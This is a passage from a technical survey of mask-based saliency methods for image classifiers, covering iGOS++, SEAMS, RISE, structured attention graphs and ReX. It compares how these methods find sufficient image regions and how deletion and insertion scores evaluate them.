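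The iGOS++ paper suggests that the two opposing terms create saddle points, where the gradient vanishes although better masks exist, and that multiplying two masks helps the search leave them. To test this, it compares the combined value f(M) − f(1 − M) after searches with two masks and with one, on 500 images. The lowest possible value is about −1, for a region that completely destroys the prediction when removed and fully preserves it when kept alone. At 28 by 28, with the paper's usual penalty weights, iGOS++ reached −0.649 and the single mask −0.374. iGOS++ also reached lower values in the three other settings tested. This is good evidence that two masks help, but the combined value leaves out the size penalty, so part of the advantage could come from choosing larger regions.

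At 28 by 28, searching for insertion alone gave an insertion score of 0.7231, almost as high as that of full iGOS++, so the second mask mainly improves the deletion score at this resolution. At 224 by 224, the full method did much better on both scores. Noise and the line search also made the most difference at high resolution, and with a fixed step size the insertion score fell below that of I-GOS.

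Removing the bilateral term improved deletion and harmed insertion at both resolutions. The same sign of adversarial masks appeared when I-GOS ran without ordinary total variation. The table doesn't show whether the bilateral term improves insertion because it follows edges or just because it penalises roughness, since no version replaces it with ordinary total variation. Khorram and colleagues compare the two only by eye, on the tiger beetle, where ordinary total variation left the mask scattered.

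### Photographs altered to fool the classifier

Requiring a small region to be enough for the label should also reveal when no local evidence supports that label. Khorram and colleagues used an adversarial attack to make VGG19 classify four ImageNet photographs as "Persian cat". They then ran iGOS++ on the original and altered versions, with masks of 28 by 28 and 224 by 224. On the originals, the class probability rose quickly as they added pixels back to the baseline image, most important first. On the altered photographs, the probability of "Persian cat" rose only after they had restored nearly the whole image, and the heatmaps highlighted nothing meaningful. I-GOS had behaved the same way on altered photographs.

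The result supports only the claim that, on these four photographs, the search did not create a small region that produces the false label. Khorram and colleagues go further and conclude that the insertion score indicates well whether a mask is adversarial. But an adversarial image differs from an adversarial mask, and the late rise may only mean that no small region produces the false label.

The curve also rose late for an unaltered photograph that the network classified wrongly and with low confidence, so a late rise does not distinguish an attack from an ordinary uncertain prediction. The experiment used one target class, one network and four photographs, which is too little to estimate how often an attack would produce no late rise or an unaltered photograph would produce one. An attacker who altered only a small patch might well produce a curve that rises early, since that patch could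 be enough for the false label.

Khorram and colleagues argue that an adversarial mask is unlikely to satisfy both objectives. This is plausible, because its pattern would have to suppress the class in one edited image and produce it in the complementary one. But they do not measure how often a mask does both. A direct test would take masks known to be adversarial on ordinary photographs and check whether they score poorly on insertion. Sufficiency alone does not rule out adversarial masks, as the artificial barn in the earlier tests of unsmoothed preservation masks shows.

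### SEAMS: searching for sufficiency alone

*From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers*, a later paper from the I-GOS group, concludes that the insertion score is significantly more important than the deletion score, because adversarial masks do so well on deletion. SEAMS, the method in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, drops deletion from the search. Its main tests use vision transformers, which cut an image into square patches and represent each patch by a list of numbers called a token.

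SEAMS first records some output g(x) of the network for the whole photograph. It then searches for a mask that minimises

average of ‖g(edited image) − g(x)‖² + 2α

where α is a limit on the average mask value, which the search adjusts along with the mask. The average runs over random crops, rotations, blurs and colour changes of the edited image, while g(x) stays fixed. The purpose of these changes is similar to that of the small shifts in Fong and Vedaldi's search, since a region has to work under all of them.

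If g is the softmax probability of a class, the squared error is smallest when the region reproduces the original probability. If the whole photograph gives 0.6, a region that gives 0.9 has the same error, 0.09, as a region that gives 0.3. iGOS++ would score the region with 0.9 higher because it maximises confidence. The squared error is closer to the definition of sufficiency as a small difference |f(x) − f(S)|, but it has a drawback for unlikely classes. If a class's probability falls from 0.1 to 0, the error is only 0.01, the same as the penalty for keeping 0.5% of the image, so the search may keep almost nothing.

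The output g can also be the network's summary of the whole image or its full set of patch tokens, and which region is enough depends on the output being preserved. For example, a small vision transformer gave a test photograph of an ice-cream sundae a probability of 0.47 for "ice cream" and 0.44 for "chocolate sauce". Preserving the first probability selected part of the white scoop, and preserving the second selected the brown drizzle on top. Each mask kept about 1.5% of the image. The mask that preserved the summary kept about 10% and covered both regions.

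### What SEAMS puts in the rest of the image

Outside the region, SEAMS mixes a blurred copy of the photograph with a strongly distorted one to keep the search from relying on colours and textures that survive blurring. But the distorted copy's share, α, starts at 25% and falls as the mask shrinks. In the class-probability masks it ended near 2%, so the replacement was about 98% blur.

The choice of replacement for the rest of the image affects the result. Across ten photographs, the masked images kept an average class probability of 0.934 when the rest was blurred, but 0.682 when it was plain grey. For a coucal, a kind of bird, the probability was 1.00 with blur and 0.26 with grey, so the blur evidently still showed much of what the network needed. *What Pixels Are Enough?* attributes the gap to the coarse context that blur preserves, and states that the regions are sufficient only together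 with the replacement.

### Why take the median of three masks?

To compare SEAMS with other methods, the researchers ran three separate searches of 500 steps per image and took the median of the three mask values at each pixel. *What Pixels Are Enough?* doesn't explain this choice, but the reason may be that the selected region varies between runs. When the researchers repeated the search on a small vision transformer with five random seeds, the selected regions overlapped by about 62% on average (the area shared by two regions divided by the area they cover together). Because the masks are almost binary, the median works like a majority vote. A pixel with values of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 gets 0.8, while one with 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 gets 0.1.

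The median removes pixels that only one search selected, but it can also discard regions that are enough for the decision. If three searches each kept a different apple from a bowl, each mask could be sufficient by itself, but the median would contain no apple.

### Results on vision transformers

One test kept only the top 10% of pixels and filled in the rest by noisy interpolation from neighbouring pixels. On the vision transformer ViT-B/16, the average class probability was 74.2% for SEAMS and 42.8% for iGOS++. A second test removed the most important pixels first and measured the area under the probability curve, where lower is better. SEAMS did worse on this test, scoring 39.7 compared with 27.4 for iGOS++. This trade-off is consistent with the ResNet50 tests of iGOS++, in which searching for insertion alone also produced a weaker deletion score.

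The 10% test also favours some masks for reasons unrelated to evidence. On a smaller transformer, keeping a random 10% of scattered pixels preserved an average probability of 51.6%, compared with 58.8% for SEAMS and 13.5% for a box in the centre. The test fills gaps by interpolation, which can rebuild much of a picture from evenly scattered pixels but not what lies outside a single compact block. iGOS++ encourages connected regions, so this may explain part of its large deficit on ViT-B/16.

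A longer search did not help on this test either. On 100 images, SEAMS preserved 79.6% after 50 steps and 73.1% after 500. *What Pixels Are Enough?* explains that longer searches produce smaller masks, which rank fewer pixels. If the test keeps 10% of the image and the mask selects only 2%, the other 8% comes from pixels that the search did little to order. A method can therefore get better at finding a small region and still score worse on a test that keeps a fixed share of the image.

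The most useful check for adversarial masks is to test them on a different network. At 10%, masks that SEAMS found on the smaller transformer preserved 53.6% of the class probability on ConvNeXt-Tiny, a convolutional network not used in the search, while random pixels preserved 43.9%. A pattern that exploited the quirks of one network would probably not transfer to another, so this advantage suggests that the masks contain some real evidence for the class. But the advantage is only about ten percentage points, much smaller than the gap between SEAMS and iGOS++ in the main comparison.

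## Is there one smallest region or many?

Repeated searches for a sufficient region can end in different places because one photograph may contain several such regions. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers*, by the I-GOS group, gives the example of a school bus. The classifier reported "school bus" with high probability when shown only a small part of the picture, and the probability stayed high when the researchers removed that part and kept everything else. The remainder was therefore a second sufficient region that shared no pixels with the first.

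How a method handles several regions depends on what it optimises. As with the photograph of seals, a preservation search tends to settle on one region, while a deletion search has to break up all of them. RISE and other methods that average many masks blend the regions into one saliency map.

A blended heatmap doesn't show how its parts work together. Suppose a heatmap gives four patches, a, b, c and d, equal importance and gives the rest of the image none. At least three different classifiers would fit it:

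| Patches kept | Label survives if a and b, or c and d, are enough | Label survives if the classifier needs all four | Label survives if any one is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | Yes | No | Yes |
| a and c | No | No | Yes |
| a | No | No | Yes |

The four patches are interchangeable under each rule, so a method that treats them symmetrically must give them equal values under every rule. Someone who saw only the heatmap could not predict whether the label would change if an object covered b and d.

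### A minimal region may not be the smallest

In the earlier example, the classifier needs either patch 1 or patches 2 and 3 together. Both {1} and {2, 3} are minimal sufficient regions, because no smaller part of either is sufficient, but only {1} is the smallest.

Removing each patch in turn and checking that the label disappears isn't enough to show that a region is minimal. Suppose a classifier gives the label when it is shown patch a alone, or a, b and c together, but not when it is shown any two of them. Removing any one patch from {a, b, c} destroys the label, so the region passes the test, but it isn't minimal because a is sufficient by itself. The same kind of reversal happened with the ladybug photograph, when a few extra pixels changed the label to newt and the full picture changed it back.

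An image can also have a huge number of minimal regions. Chockler, Kelly and Kroening (2023), in *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers*, prove that it can have as many minimal regions as there are ways to choose half of its pixels. Their example is a classifier that labels an image "green" if at least half of the pixels are green. In an entirely green image, every choice of half the pixels is a minimal sufficient region. Four pixels give 6 such regions, and a grid of 49 patches gives about 63 trillion. They are all the same size, so this image has no single smallest region either.

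### Structured attention graphs

To see how often real photographs contain several regions, Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, divided each ImageNet picture into 7 by 7 patches. They call a set of patches S sufficient if

p(S) ≥ 0.9 · p(x)

where p(x) is the softmax probability of the class on the whole photograph and p(S) is its probability when only S remains. They also require the probability to fall below this threshold when any patch is removed from S.

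The beam search starts from the single patches that an existing heatmap ranks highest. With a beam width of 15, it extends each of 15 sets in 15 ways by adding one highly ranked patch, runs the classifier on all 225 results and keeps the 15 with the highest probabilities. Growing from one patch to ten takes about 2,000 classifier runs, a tiny fraction of what testing every set would need. However, the search can miss a region by discarding a lower-scoring set that would have led to it.

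On the VGG network, the search found a sufficient set of at most ten patches, about 20% of the area, for roughly 80% of the photographs. Ranking the patches by Grad-CAM or I-GOS heatmaps found such a set for only about half. These tests set the hidden pixels to zero. When the hidden pixels were blurred instead, even more photographs had a small sufficient set. Shitole and colleagues suggest this is because blur avoids artificial edges.

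The number of sets per photograph is less clear, because two of their tables are inconsistent. For sets with no patch in common, one table gives an average of 1.87 and a most common number of 2, but in the other, 79% of the photographs had only one set. These figures cannot both describe the same counts. If two sets may share one patch, the average in the first table is 4.51, while the second still gives one set for 59% of the photographs. The later retrospective reports that about 30% of images have more than one set, which agrees with the second table.

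A structured attention graph shows three sufficient sets of patches at the top, chosen to overlap as little as possible. Below each set, it shows what remains after removing one patch, then another, with the class probability at every step. A branch ends when the probability falls below 40%.

One graph shows why VGG labelled a photograph of a seashore "shopping cart". A coastal fence and its reflection together gave "shopping cart" a probability of more than 83%. The fence alone gave 52%, and the reflection alone was not enough. A heatmap could highlight both, but it would not show that the fence alone supports the label much better than the reflection alone.

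Shitole and colleagues read these graphs as logical rules, such as "the label holds if these patches are present, or if those are". This assumes that adding patches never lowers the score. If a classifier breaks this assumption, the graph is still correct for the sets of patches that were tested, but a reader can't safely infer that the label holds when other parts of the photograph are visible too.

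### Do several regions help people predict the classifier?

Shitole and colleagues tested structured attention graphs on 60 engineering students. Each student answered ten questions about which of two partly covered copies of a photograph the classifier would score higher. Students who saw the graphs got 8.6 right on average, compared with 5.4 for I-GOS heatmaps, 5.3 for Grad-CAM and an expected 5 for guessing. According to the retrospective, accuracy without any explanation was 57%, so the heatmaps did not help.

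However, the task suited the graphs. According to the retrospective, it used photographs with several sufficient regions, where a single heatmap is expected to mislead. Unlike a heatmap, a graph also lists the classifier's probabilities for many partly covered versions of the photograph. The study therefore shows that people can use this extra information, but not how much of the benefit came from seeing several regions.

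In a follow-up with 40 more students, those who saw only the three sets at the top scored significantly lower than those who saw the full graph, which suggests that the effects of removing patches were an important part of the explanation. The full version also let students click on an answer to highlight the related parts of the graph, and the retrospective reports that this raised accuracy from 66% to 86%. Students still spent about 70% longer on the questions than with heatmaps.

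*Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (Rathore and Tadepalli, 2025) combines sufficient sets from many photographs to reduce the amount of information. The method keeps the 90% threshold but replaces the square patches with segments that follow the picture's colours and outlines. It then names the object part in each segment and searches for a short list of rules, such as "head, wing and beak", that covers as many photographs of a class as possible. It names the parts by matching each photograph to a labelled one. These names were right for about 84% of segments on average, so some rules may name the wrong part.

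### ReX and the pixels that keep the top label

Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, use neither a fixed grid nor a probability threshold. Their tool, ReX, takes its definition from the theory of actual causality, a formal account of when one event causes another. An explanation is a minimal set of pixels that gives the photograph's top label when a fixed value replaces every other pixel. (If the classifier gives that label to a completely masked image, the explanation is the empty set.)

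The theory also assigns each pixel a degree of responsibility. This is 1 divided by the size of the smallest explanation that contains the pixel, or 0 if no explanation contains it. In the example where patch 1 is enough alone and patches 2 and 3 are enough together, patch 1 has a responsibility of 1, and the other two have 0.5 each. Computing this exactly for every pixel would require testing every subset of the image, so ReX estimates it:

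1. Divide the image at random into four rectangles.
2. Mask every combination of rectangles and record which combinations keep the label.
3. Divide the rectangles in the successful combinations into four again and repeat. If the label needs two rectangles together, keep one whole while dividing the other.
4. Stop when the pieces contain fewer than ten pixels or all have the same responsibility.
5. Repeat from a new random division, usually 20 times in all, and average the results into a ranking of pixels.
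6. Add pixels to the masked image in order of this ranking until the top label returns.

The number of classifier runs grows at most linearly with the number of pixels. The method needs no gradients, so it works on a classifier that returns only its top label. The final set is sufficient, because the classifier has produced the label from it, but it may not be minimal.

This last problem is worse when an image has several sufficient regions. Suppose {a, b} and {c, d} are both sufficient, and the ranking is a, c, b, d. ReX would add a, c and b before the label returned, although a and b are sufficient without c. The same can happen with any heatmap that combines two regions into one ranking.

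Chockler and colleagues say the sets ReX finds on real images are very close to minimal, noting that they average 3 to 5% of the image, less than those from other methods that need no access to the network's internals. This is good evidence that ReX finds smaller sets than those methods, but it doesn't show how close the sets are to minimal, because nobody knows the true minimum for these images.

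The main example is a bus with a person standing in front of it. After 30 rounds, the ranking had high values on both sides of the person, and ReX could extract two different sufficient sets from it. One was part of the rear tyre, and the other was mostly the front tyre but also needed a tiny piece of the rear one. After 100 rounds, the rear tyre dominated the ranking and the front tyre was much fainter, so anyone who looked only at the top-ranked set would have missed the front tyre.

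MultEX, from Chockler, Kelly and Kroening's paper on multiple explanations, searches the ReX ranking for such alternatives. It places a circle at random on the image and shows the classifier only the pixels inside. If the classifier doesn't return the label, MultEX enlarges the circle, then moves it towards pixels with higher responsibility. Once the classifier returns the label, MultEX extracts a smaller set of pixels from inside the circle. It repeats the search from other starting points.

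In a photograph of a tennis player that ResNet50 labelled "racket", MultEX found two sets that included part of the racket and a third that contained only part of the player's shorts. The shorts gave "racket" a probability of 0.25, compared with 0.23 for each of the other two sets. A search that returned only one of the racket sets would have made the classifier look reliable. However, the shorts may have little effect when the racket is visible. Testing this would require removing them from the full photograph.

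### Does a relative score threshold make almost anything sufficient?

The two approaches use different criteria for when a region is sufficient. In *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025) object that structured attention graphs set the threshold as a fraction of the original probability, which can be arbitrarily low. With a low enough threshold, any set of patches would count as sufficient, even if the classifier gave another class a higher probability.

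If a region must keep 90% of the class's original probability, this objection applies only when that probability is at most about 0.56. A class with a probability above 0.5 always ranks first, because the probabilities add up to 1. If the whole photograph gives the class a probability of 0.6, a region that keeps 90% of that gives it at least 0.54, so the label stays the same. If the photograph gives it 0.2, a region can pass with 0.18 while another class has 0.8.

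Chockler and colleagues measured the problem when they compared MultEX with the graph method's beam search on 3,923 ImageNet photographs, using ResNet50. With the usual threshold of 90%, the classifier still gave the photograph's top label for 94% of the sets that the beam search found. With a threshold of 1%, it did so for only 2%, and for one set the original label ranked 831st out of 1,000. The threshold must therefore be high, but these results don't discredit the 90% that Shitole and colleagues used.

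Testing only the label has the opposite weakness, since it accepted the washbasin region that gave its class a probability of just 0.04. Kelly, Chanchal and Blake acknowledge that their sets sometimes have very low probabilities and leave open whether some are too low to take seriously. Kelly and Chockler later added a relative threshold of their own. Their δ-confident explanations must keep the top label and reach at least δ times the original probability. This is the best of the three tests because it answers the objection and excludes regions where the top label has only a tiny probability.

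### How many photographs have several regions?

The test used strongly affects how common multiple regions appear to be. The table combines the second of the conflicting counts from Shitole and colleagues with the comparison by Chockler and colleagues. The ResNet50 percentages are calculated from their counts of photographs.

| Search and network | A region must keep | Overlap allowed | Photographs with more than one region |
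|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search, VGG | 90% of the probability | None | At least 18% |
| Beam search, VGG | 90% of the probability | One patch | At least 31% |
| Beam search, ResNet50 | 90% of the probability | None | 30% |
| MultEX, ResNet50 | The label and 90% of the probability | None | 48% |
| MultEX, ResNet50 | The label only | None | 92% |

Dropping the probability requirement nearly doubles the MultEX figure, because small regions with low probabilities then count. With similar requirements, MultEX still finds several regions more often than beam search does on ResNet50, probably because it isn't tied to a grid. Its regions covered about 8% of the image on average, against about 14% for beam search, so more of them fit without overlapping.

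### Necessary and complete regions

One could try to get a unique answer by adding requirements that the region must meet. Kelly and Chockler define a necessary explanation as a minimal set of pixels whose removal from the full photograph changes the label. A complete explanation is a set that is both sufficient and necessary in this sense and contains no smaller set that is both.

Complete explanations overlap more than sufficient ones. If adding pixels never changes a correct label to another, every destroying region overlaps every sufficient one, so any two complete explanations share at least one pixel, though they need not be identical. Suppose a classifier gives the label when at least two of three patches are visible. Any pair is sufficient, and removing any pair destroys the label, so the image has three different complete explanations.

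Kelly and Chockler also ask how many more pixels are needed to match the original probability, by default to four decimal places. Across three networks, the sufficient sets from ReX covered about 4% of the image on average, while the sets that also met the other two requirements covered about 53%. The two figures measure different things, and reporting either as the share of the image that the classifier uses would be misleading.

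Kelly and Chockler define a stricter version of sufficiency, which must hold for a whole set of replacements for the rest of the image. In *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations*, Wang, Khosravi and Van den Broeck (2021) instead look for the simplest set of features that gives a strong probabilistic guarantee about the classifier's behaviour. Both definitions would exclude regions that are sufficient only with one particular background, but neither guarantees a unique region.

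### What can a search promise?

Finding the smallest sufficient region is NP-hard, and even checking a proposed answer can be difficult. According to Kelly and Chockler, deciding whether a given region is a minimal sufficient one is co-NP-complete, and they prove the same for necessary and complete explanations. Anyone can refute a claim of minimality by producing a smaller sufficient part, but no known efficient method can always confirm that no such part exists. Chockler, Kelly and Kroening prove that the corresponding problem for a second region is just as hard, even when one minimal region is already known.

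On a coarse grid, some of these checks are still possible. A region of ten patches has 1,023 smaller parts, including the empty one, so a computer can test them all to establish that the region is minimal on that grid. Establishing that it is the smallest would require testing every set of up to nine patches anywhere in the image. A 7 by 7 grid has about 2.6 billion such sets, and testing them would take a month for a single photograph at 1,000 classifier runs per second. At the level of pixels, even the check for minimality is infeasible, because the average ReX set contains 2,173 pixels and therefore has about 2²¹⁷³ parts.

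Gradient searches such as I-GOS, and greedy ones such as ReX, avoid these checks by following a single path or ranking. They can therefore guarantee that a region passes the chosen test, but not that it is minimal, smallest or unique.

A search can, however, prove that an image has several minimal regions. If two sufficient regions share no pixels, each contains at least one minimal region, and these must be different as long as the baseline alone doesn't produce the label. The counts of non-overlapping regions are therefore lower bounds on the number of minimal regions, even if none of the reported regions is itself minimal. Failing to find a second region is much weaker evidence that only one exists. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* states that multiple explanations do not occur in its brain scans and skin images, which is plausible for pictures with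 a single lesion, but an approximate search could have missed some.

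## How are the highlighted regions scored, and what do the scores show?

Because there is no guarantee that the region a search finds is the smallest, researchers compare methods by their average deletion and insertion scores over many images. The main comparison for I-GOS and iGOS++ uses 5,000 random ImageNet photographs and two convolutional networks, ResNet50 and VGG19. Both networks are older than the vision transformers used to test SEAMS, so the results may not hold for current classifiers.

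### RISE and its random masks

RISE is a useful rival to the mask searches because it optimises nothing and needs no gradients. It sets each cell of a 7 by 7 grid to 0 or 1 at random, enlarges the grid smoothly to the size of the photograph and runs the classifier on the masked copy. After N such masks, the importance of pixel u is

(1 / (N · E)) · Σᵢ f(Mᵢ) · Mᵢ(u)

where f(Mᵢ) is the softmax probability of the class under mask Mᵢ, and E is the average mask value. With many masks, this is roughly the average probability among the masks that keep pixel u.

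RISE can detect evidence that a sliding square misses. Suppose an image has two relevant patches and a third that makes no difference to the score, and each mask keeps each patch independently with probability one half. Under the max rule, where either relevant patch is enough, the average score is 1 among masks that keep patch 1 and 0.75 among masks that keep the irrelevant patch. Under the min rule, where both are needed, the averages are 0.5 and 0.25. RISE therefore ranks the relevant patches above the irrelevant one in both cases.

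RISE's weakness is sampling noise. Qi and colleagues used 8,000 masks for ResNet50, so about 4,000 of them keep any given cell. If the probability typically varies by 0.3 from mask to mask, each cell's average is uncertain by about 0.3/√4000, or 0.005. RISE can't reliably rank two cells whose averages differ by less than that, which may be why its heatmaps sometimes highlight irrelevant background.

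### The scores on ResNet50 and VGG19

Each cell below gives the deletion score (lower is better), then the insertion score (higher is better). The scores come from Khorram and colleagues, and those for the older methods match the ones from Qi and colleagues.

| ResNet50 | 7 × 7 | 28 × 28 | 224 × 224 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | – | – | 0.0907 / 0.2921 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.1675 / 0.6521 | – | – |
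| RISE | – | – | 0.1196 / 0.5637 |
| 2017 mask method | 0.2259 / 0.6003 | 0.1151 / 0.5559 | 0.0468 / 0.4962 |
| I-GOS | 0.1607 / 0.6632 | 0.1059 / 0.5986 | 0.0420 / 0.5846 |
| iGOS++ | 0.1810 / 0.7332 | 0.0929 / 0.7284 | 0.0328 / 0.7261 |

| VGG19 | 14 × 14 | 28 × 28 | 224 × 224 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | – | – | 0.0663 / 0.2551 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.1527 / 0.5938 | – | – |
| RISE | – | – | 0.1082 / 0.5139 |
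| 2017 mask method | 0.1753 / 0.5647 | 0.1056 / 0.5335 | 0.0482 / 0.4158 |
| I-GOS | 0.1213 / 0.6387 | 0.0899 / 0.5701 | 0.0336 / 0.5246 |
| iGOS++ | 0.1123 / 0.7061 | 0.0796 / 0.7066 | 0.0344 / 0.6537 |

Scores can be compared fairly only within a column, because Qi and colleagues remove pixels at the heatmap's resolution. With a 7 by 7 heatmap, each step removes a block of 32 by 32 pixels from the image, whereas a 224 by 224 heatmap lets them remove the most damaging pixels one by one. High resolution therefore favours deletion, while low resolution favours insertion because each added block includes surrounding pixels. We cannot tell from Grad-CAM's 0.1675 and RISE's 0.1196 on ResNet50 which method ranks the evidence better.

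RISE is also at a disadvantage within its own column, because it is compared on deletion with methods that can pick out single pixels. Its heatmaps have 224 by 224 values, but they are smooth because they come from 7 by 7 masks.

The results for integrated gradients show why the deletion score alone is a poor guide. On both networks, the method beats RISE on deletion, but not the three mask searches, and has by far the worst insertion score. Removing the scattered pixels it ranks highest damages the image quickly, but adding them to a blurred image gives the classifier little to recognise.

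iGOS++ has the best insertion score in every column, between about 11 and 25% above I-GOS. Khorram and colleagues also describe it as superior at all resolutions, but their tables contain two exceptions. At 7 by 7 on ResNet50, its deletion score of 0.1810 is worse than Grad-CAM's 0.1675 and I-GOS's 0.1607. At 224 by 224 on VGG19, I-GOS is ahead on deletion by 0.0008, which is too little to matter.

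### Scoring a method on what it optimises

A deletion curve records the class score under a series of masks. The 2017 mask method and I-GOS search for a mask that lowers this score, so the deletion test measures nearly the same quantity they minimise. Qi and colleagues acknowledge the similarity. They also used the same blurred image in the search and in the scoring. The integrated gradients maps were computed relative to a grey image, so the test scored them with a blurred image they were not built for.

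The risk can be seen in a made-up example where a classifier is given an image with two patches, one showing the object and one at the border. Blurring the border patch happens to create a pattern that resembles another class, but painting it grey has no effect.

| Patches replaced | Probability with blur | Probability with grey |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Object | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Border | 0.1 | 0.9 |
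| Both | 0 | 0 |

A search that uses blur will choose the border. If we also score the rankings with blur, putting the border first gives a deletion score of 0.275, and putting the object first gives 0.375 (lower is better). If we score with grey instead, the border ranking gets 0.675 and the object ranking 0.325. Only by scoring with grey can we tell that the search found an effect of the blur.

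Optimising the measured quantity is reasonable when the goal is to find a small region that lowers the classifier's score when blurred, because a lower deletion score is then a better answer. The circularity matters when deletion scores are used to show that one heatmap reflects the classifier's use of evidence better than another, because some of the methods were in effect optimised for that score.

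### Does the insertion score solve the problem?

Qi and colleagues reply that the insertion score exposes adversarial masks, because the pixels these masks select usually contain too little evidence to restore the class score. This is a good reply for I-GOS, which does not optimise the insertion score. At 224 by 224 on ResNet50, I-GOS reached an insertion score of 0.5846, compared with 0.4962 for the 2017 method. The 2017 method did not optimise insertion either, and both used the same blur, so this gain is better evidence for I-GOS than its lower deletion score. The evidence is not fully independent, though, because Qi and colleagues used the penalty weights that worked best for each method.

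The insertion score can also be misleading. A blurry heatmap that covers the object and much of the background can score well because it adds large connected areas early. Both papers therefore recommend reading the two scores together.

That advice offers less protection with iGOS++, which optimises both. A successful search for regions that preserve the class should do well on insertion, so the method's large lead there is no longer an independent check. A fairer test would use a replacement that the search did not use.

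*What Pixels Are Enough?*, the SEAMS paper, contains two such tests on the vision transformer ViT-B/16. The first removes pixels from least to most important and fills them with the average colour. A higher area under the probability curve is better here, and iGOS++ scored 59.3 to integrated gradients' 54.0. The second, described earlier, keeps the top 10% of pixels and fills in the rest by noisy interpolation, a technique called ROAD. Here integrated gradients did better, preserving an average class probability of 51.0%, compared with 42.8% for iGOS++. The ranking also reversed on a second transformer, DeiT-III-B/16, where iGOS++ scored 65.3 to integrated gradients' 44.7 in the first test, but 45.1% to 49.6% in the second.

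Some of this reversal probably comes from the interpolation, which favours scattered pixels. Scatter can't explain all of it, because gradient times input also gives scattered maps and preserved only 27.5% on ViT-B/16. The two tests also differ in how many pixels they keep, and a rival team ran iGOS++ here and may have tuned it less carefully than its developers would have. Even so, the results show that iGOS++'s lead over integrated gradients on the older networks depends on the test, though not that its masks are adversarial.

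### Training a network directly on the scores

*Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) is fully circular because it optimises the evaluation scores directly. Its method, AHA (Amortized Hybrid Attribution), trains a network to produce heatmaps with the lowest possible deletion score and the highest possible insertion score.

The obstacle is that both scores depend only on the order of the pixels. A slight change to a heatmap value usually leaves the order as it was, so the gradient is zero, and when two pixels do change places the score jumps. AHA replaces the strict order with a soft one. If a(i) is the heatmap value of region i, and p(j) is a target value for rank j that falls in equal steps from 1, the method computes how well each region fits each rank:

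L(i, j) = −(a(i) − p(j))²

The method adds random noise to a matrix of scores so that training tries different orders of the regions, then divides by a temperature τ and takes the exponential. It rescales the rows and columns in turn until each adds up to 1. Each entry in the resulting matrix is the share of a rank that belongs to a region.

With two regions, the targets are 1 and 0.5. In this example, τ is 0.1 and we leave out the noise. If the heatmap values are 0.9 and 0.6, the first region gets 82% of the top rank and the second gets 18%, so the first deletion step fades them by those amounts. If the values are 0.76 and 0.74, the shares are about 52% and 48%, and the step fades both regions by about half. Moving the values apart now changes the masks smoothly, and the gradient shows whether this improves the scores.

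Schinagl and colleagues warn that training on single pixels could exploit fine patterns that the classifier happens to be vulnerable to. They therefore rank the cells of a grid and penalise isolated peaks in the heatmap. The grid's position and size change at random, with between 7 and 28 cells on each side. Training the network for ViT-B/16 took about 4.5 hours on four graphics cards. The trained network produces a heatmap in 0.016 seconds, but every new classifier needs its own training run.

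On the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, AHA had an average deletion score of 0.138 and an insertion score of 0.611. TIS, which removes sets of patch tokens and records the effect on the output, was slightly worse on deletion, at 0.142, and better on insertion, at 0.638. After three further training steps on each test image, AHA's deletion score fell to 0.122 and its insertion score rose to 0.649, both better than TIS's. Those steps optimise the two scores on the same image being scored, so the improvement is weak evidence that the heatmap became a better explanation.

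A comparison on 5,000 images with ROAD is more informative, because AHA did not use ROAD in training. The comparison includes MDA (Metric-Driven Attributions), which searches each image for the patch ranking with the best deletion and insertion scores. The middle column gives the insertion score minus the deletion score. The last column gives the gap between the results of removing the least important pixels first and removing the most important first, using ROAD's interpolation. Higher is better in both columns.

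| Method | Insertion minus deletion | Gap with ROAD |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-CX | 0.486 | 0.463 |
| TIS | 0.565 | 0.543 |
| MDA | 0.624 | 0.498 |
| AHA, no extra steps | 0.716 | 0.555 |

MDA does better than TIS on the scores MDA optimises, but worse with ROAD. AHA stays first, but its lead over TIS shrinks from 0.151 to 0.012. All four methods score closer together with ROAD, so the gap sizes are not strictly comparable. However, MDA's fall from second to third is strong evidence that optimising the scores can improve them without improving other measures as much. AHA's continued lead suggests that what it learned was at least partly general.

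Schinagl and colleagues also tested ViT-B/16 with heatmaps from a version of AHA trained to explain a different network, ViT-B/32. On correctly classified images, the difference between the insertion and deletion scores fell from 0.715 to 0.650, still above the 0.624 that MDA achieved with heatmaps made for ViT-B/16 itself. They suggest that accurate networks rely on similar evidence in the object. That is plausible, but it also means a high score doesn't show that a heatmap captures anything specific to the classifier it is supposed to explain.

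### What happens when the edited image looks strange

Every deletion test also uses off-distribution images, since photographs with black, grey or blurred patches are unlike the ordinary photographs the classifier was trained on. The class probability may drop because the patch hides evidence or because its strange appearance affects the classifier's output, and the deletion score doesn't separate these effects.

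The choice of replacement can greatly change the scores. For integrated gradients on ViT-B/16, Schinagl and colleagues report a deletion score of 0.156 with black, 0.175 with the average colour and 0.227 with blur. The difference between black and blur, 0.071, is twice the difference between integrated gradients and TIS when both use black. Blur gives higher deletion scores at least partly because it leaves some evidence visible.

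On ViT-B/16, the choice of replacement had a large effect on the scores but little effect on the ranking of methods. Schinagl and colleagues list ten entries for this classifier, counting AHA with and without extra steps. Their order on deletion was the same with the average colour and with blur, and with black only two neighbouring methods changed places. This agreement is reassuring, but it cannot rule out an error that all three replacements share.

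### Retraining, interpolation and generated patches

Researchers have tried several ways to keep blank patches from being unfamiliar to the classifier. ROAR (remove and retrain), a test by Hooker and colleagues, replaces the highest-ranked pixels in both the training and test images, then trains a new classifier on the altered training images so that it is used to the patches. If accuracy drops, the missing pixels contained information that the new classifier could not find elsewhere. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) notes that several heatmap methods did little better than a random ranking on this test.

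However, ROAR tests a different classifier from the one the heatmap explains. If two patches both reveal the class and the original network uses only the first, a correct heatmap highlights the first. After ROAR removes that patch, the new network learns to use the second and is just as accurate, so ROAR counts the correct heatmap as a failure. The test also takes a lot of compute, because each method and each fraction of removed pixels needs its own training run.

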